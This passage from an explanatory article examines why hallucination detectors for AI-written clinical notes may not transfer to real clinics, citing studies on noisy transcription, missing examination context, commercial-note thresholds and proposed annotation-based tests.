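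The pilot used newer reasoning models, which probably helped. But the underlying paper's title, as epocrates gives it, refers to "physician-reported safety outcomes", and busy doctors report the errors they notice. In Bergman and colleagues' comparison of paired notes, an automated reviewer found errors in about four times as many notes as clinicians did. The pilot therefore can't show how much of the improvement since GPT-4 came from better summaries and how much from a less thorough review.

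### When the transcript is wrong

Most of the detectors tested on SOAP notes compare the note with the transcript, so they can't catch a speech recognition error that the scribe has copied.

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, measured how background noise affects the safety of AI-written clinical records. They mixed recordings of offices, cafeterias and traffic into 272 simulated consultations. Whisper, a widely used speech recogniser, transcribed the clean and noisy versions, and the same LLM turned each transcript into a structured clinical record. GPT-5.2 then compared each record with a physician-corrected list of facts. The researchers counted a record as unsafe if it contained at least one error that could plausibly put the patient at higher risk.

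| Recording | Words wrong in transcript | Unsafe records |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 16.5% | 13.6% |
| Speech 15 decibels above the noise | 17.3% | 27.2% |
| Speech 10 decibels above the noise | 18.0% | 25.7% |
| Speech 5 decibels above the noise | 20.6% | 40.4% |

The mildest noise added about seven wrong words per thousand but doubled the share of unsafe records. Small changes in wording can cause this. One patient said, "I don't see that larger circular rash", and the transcript dropped "don't". Another could climb three or four "flights of stairs" before feeling breathless, which became three or four "steps". In a third case, two hours of pain became two days.

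Other people's voices did more harm than steady noise. Even at the mildest level, 66.9% of records were unsafe. In one example, an ankle consultation picked up a question about blood in the stool and the words "I take Metformin". If a scribe wrote that the patient took metformin, a detector would find a clear statement supporting it.

Jiang and colleagues also tried a safeguard similar to a transcript-based detector. A second LLM pass removed unsupported content, and a program deleted any safety-critical entry without an exact quotation from the transcript. In the loudest steady noise, the share of unsafe records fell from 40.4% to 33.5%, still above the 13.6% for clean recordings. The safeguard could remove things the LLM had invented, but a misheard sentence could pass the quotation check because the wrong words were in the transcript.

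These percentages may not apply to commercial scribes, which may use better microphones and recognition software. Jiang and colleagues also added the noise afterwards, used one recogniser and relied on an LLM to grade the records. Comparing clean and noisy versions of the same consultation gives stronger evidence than any single rate.

Repetition can sometimes repair a misheard word. In *Evaluating Robustness of LLM-Based Ambient Scribes for SOAP Note Generation*, Latif, Faisal and colleagues (2026) tested eight LLM-based note writers by introducing controlled errors into the transcripts instead of adding noise to audio. The note writers used information elsewhere in the conversation to recover from 38.6% of the errors. Reversed negatives and medical words that sound alike were more likely to reach the note when nothing else in the conversation corrected them. The breathless woman denies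 chest pain only once, with a single "No", so if the recogniser misses it, nothing later in the conversation restores it.

Latif and colleagues also compared the AI notes with clinicians' reference notes and found that the transcript supported 92% of the facts the AI seemed to have added. A detector therefore still needs the transcript, even though the transcript can be wrong. Developers could add a second speech recogniser and warn the doctor when a line in the note depends on words that the two transcribed differently. This wouldn't help if both made the same mistake, and it would add false alarms, so it needs testing.

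### What the clinician saw or read

Even a perfect transcript leaves out what a doctor finds but doesn't say aloud. A detector that requires every finding to appear in the transcript would flag "bibasal crackles" even if the doctor had heard them, but one that accepts routine examination findings without that support could miss invented ones.

Doctors could solve part of this by saying their findings aloud. The software could also record whether the consultation took place in person. A doctor can't listen to a patient's chest by telephone, so a detector with that information could flag a line reporting how the chest sounded.

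The patient's chart could confirm other statements, such as that the woman's "water tablet" is furosemide, which the conversation alone can't establish. But charts go out of date. If nobody had updated hers since February, it would still list 40 mg, and a detector that accepted support from either source would pass a draft giving 40 mg as her current dose. When the sources disagree, the detector should show the doctor both the chart entry and the patient's remark.

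Even a full record won't contain everything a clinician knows. The doctors who wrote the original hospital summaries in VeriFact's test had talked to patients and colleagues and could read notes that MIMIC-III lacks. VeriFact matched the majority label on only 79.2% of the atomic facts from their summaries, even when "not supported" and "not addressed" counted as the same answer. Chung and colleagues warn that performance on AI drafts may fall towards that level once clinicians add their own knowledge. They also note that a "not addressed" statement may be a hallucination or new information that the clinician wants to record. Only the clinician can tell which, so a detector should flag the statement for confirmation rather than as an error.

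### Thresholds on commercial notes

A detector may also need a new threshold even when the type of document stays the same. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the false-alarm rate of the single prompt for finding omissions rose from 6.2% on constructed notes to 44.2% on commercial ones before Fox and colleagues reset its threshold. The false-alarm rate of the best of the eight simple judges rose less, from 6.5% to 9.8%, while the share of notes with omissions that it flagged rose from 8.3% to 29.9%.

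The single prompt flagged any note that scored below 10. Between 90% and 94% of the clean constructed notes scored 10, but only 56% of the commercial notes with no known error did. Real notes leave out more facts. The pipeline that checks each fact separately counted an average of 2.0 facts as missing from each commercial note, compared with 1.1 from each constructed note.

Fox and colleagues reset the threshold to flag notes that scored below 8 instead of below 10. This made the false alarms manageable, but the prompt then missed two-thirds of the notes with verified omissions. They also chose the new threshold on the same 261 notes they used to test it, so it might do worse on new notes.

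One threshold may not suit every scribe. With the original threshold, the single prompt's false-alarm rate ranged from 30% to 71% across the three scribes. A hospital that changed its scribe would need to recalibrate the threshold, and it might also need to do so after a major update to the same scribe.

No one seems to have tested commercial notes for unsupported statements in the same way. *CARE* suggests that those thresholds would also need resetting, since the share of sentences it had to flag was several times higher when a different model wrote the notes.

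### Tests that would show transfer

A convincing test would start with recordings from real clinics and give annotators more information than the detector has. They would label every statement in the AI-written notes three times:

1. With the transcript alone, which is what most detectors receive.
2. With the audio as well. Statements that change from supported to unsupported are speech recognition errors that a transcript-based detector can't catch.
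3. With the chart, device readings and the clinician's own account of the examination. Statements that change from unsupported to supported are false alarms caused by missing context.

The researchers would set the detector's threshold on ordinary SOAP notes and leave it unchanged for the first run on the new data. They would then recalibrate the threshold on part of that data and test the detector on the rest. If the detector did badly in the first run but well in the second, only the threshold would have failed to transfer. If it did badly in both, it would need more than recalibration.

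They would need to repeat this for several specialties, languages and types of document, and report each group separately. For the audio part, NEJM Clinician describes a useful model, a study led by the Veterans Health Administration in which 11 scribes and three clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings. Two of the recorded visits included accents, one had a noisy room and one had speakers talking through masks. But the study used only five simulated visits, too few to separate the effect of an accent from the effect of the patient's illness.

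A rough calculation shows how many notes each group would need. To measure a recall of about 80% to within ten percentage points either way, researchers need about 61 real errors:

1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.1² ≈ 61

Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of sentences, in notes averaging 29 sentences. At that rate, each combination of specialty, language and document type would need about 145 notes. VeriFact's clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling, or about 2.4 minutes per label. At that pace, three clinicians would need about 500 hours in total to each label all 145 notes once. Consultations are quicker to search than hospital records, but the second and third rounds would add to the time.

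Researchers could reduce the work by having annotators recheck only some statements against the audio and chart. They could sensibly start with doses, drug names, allergies and negative answers, because a single misheard word can change or reverse them.
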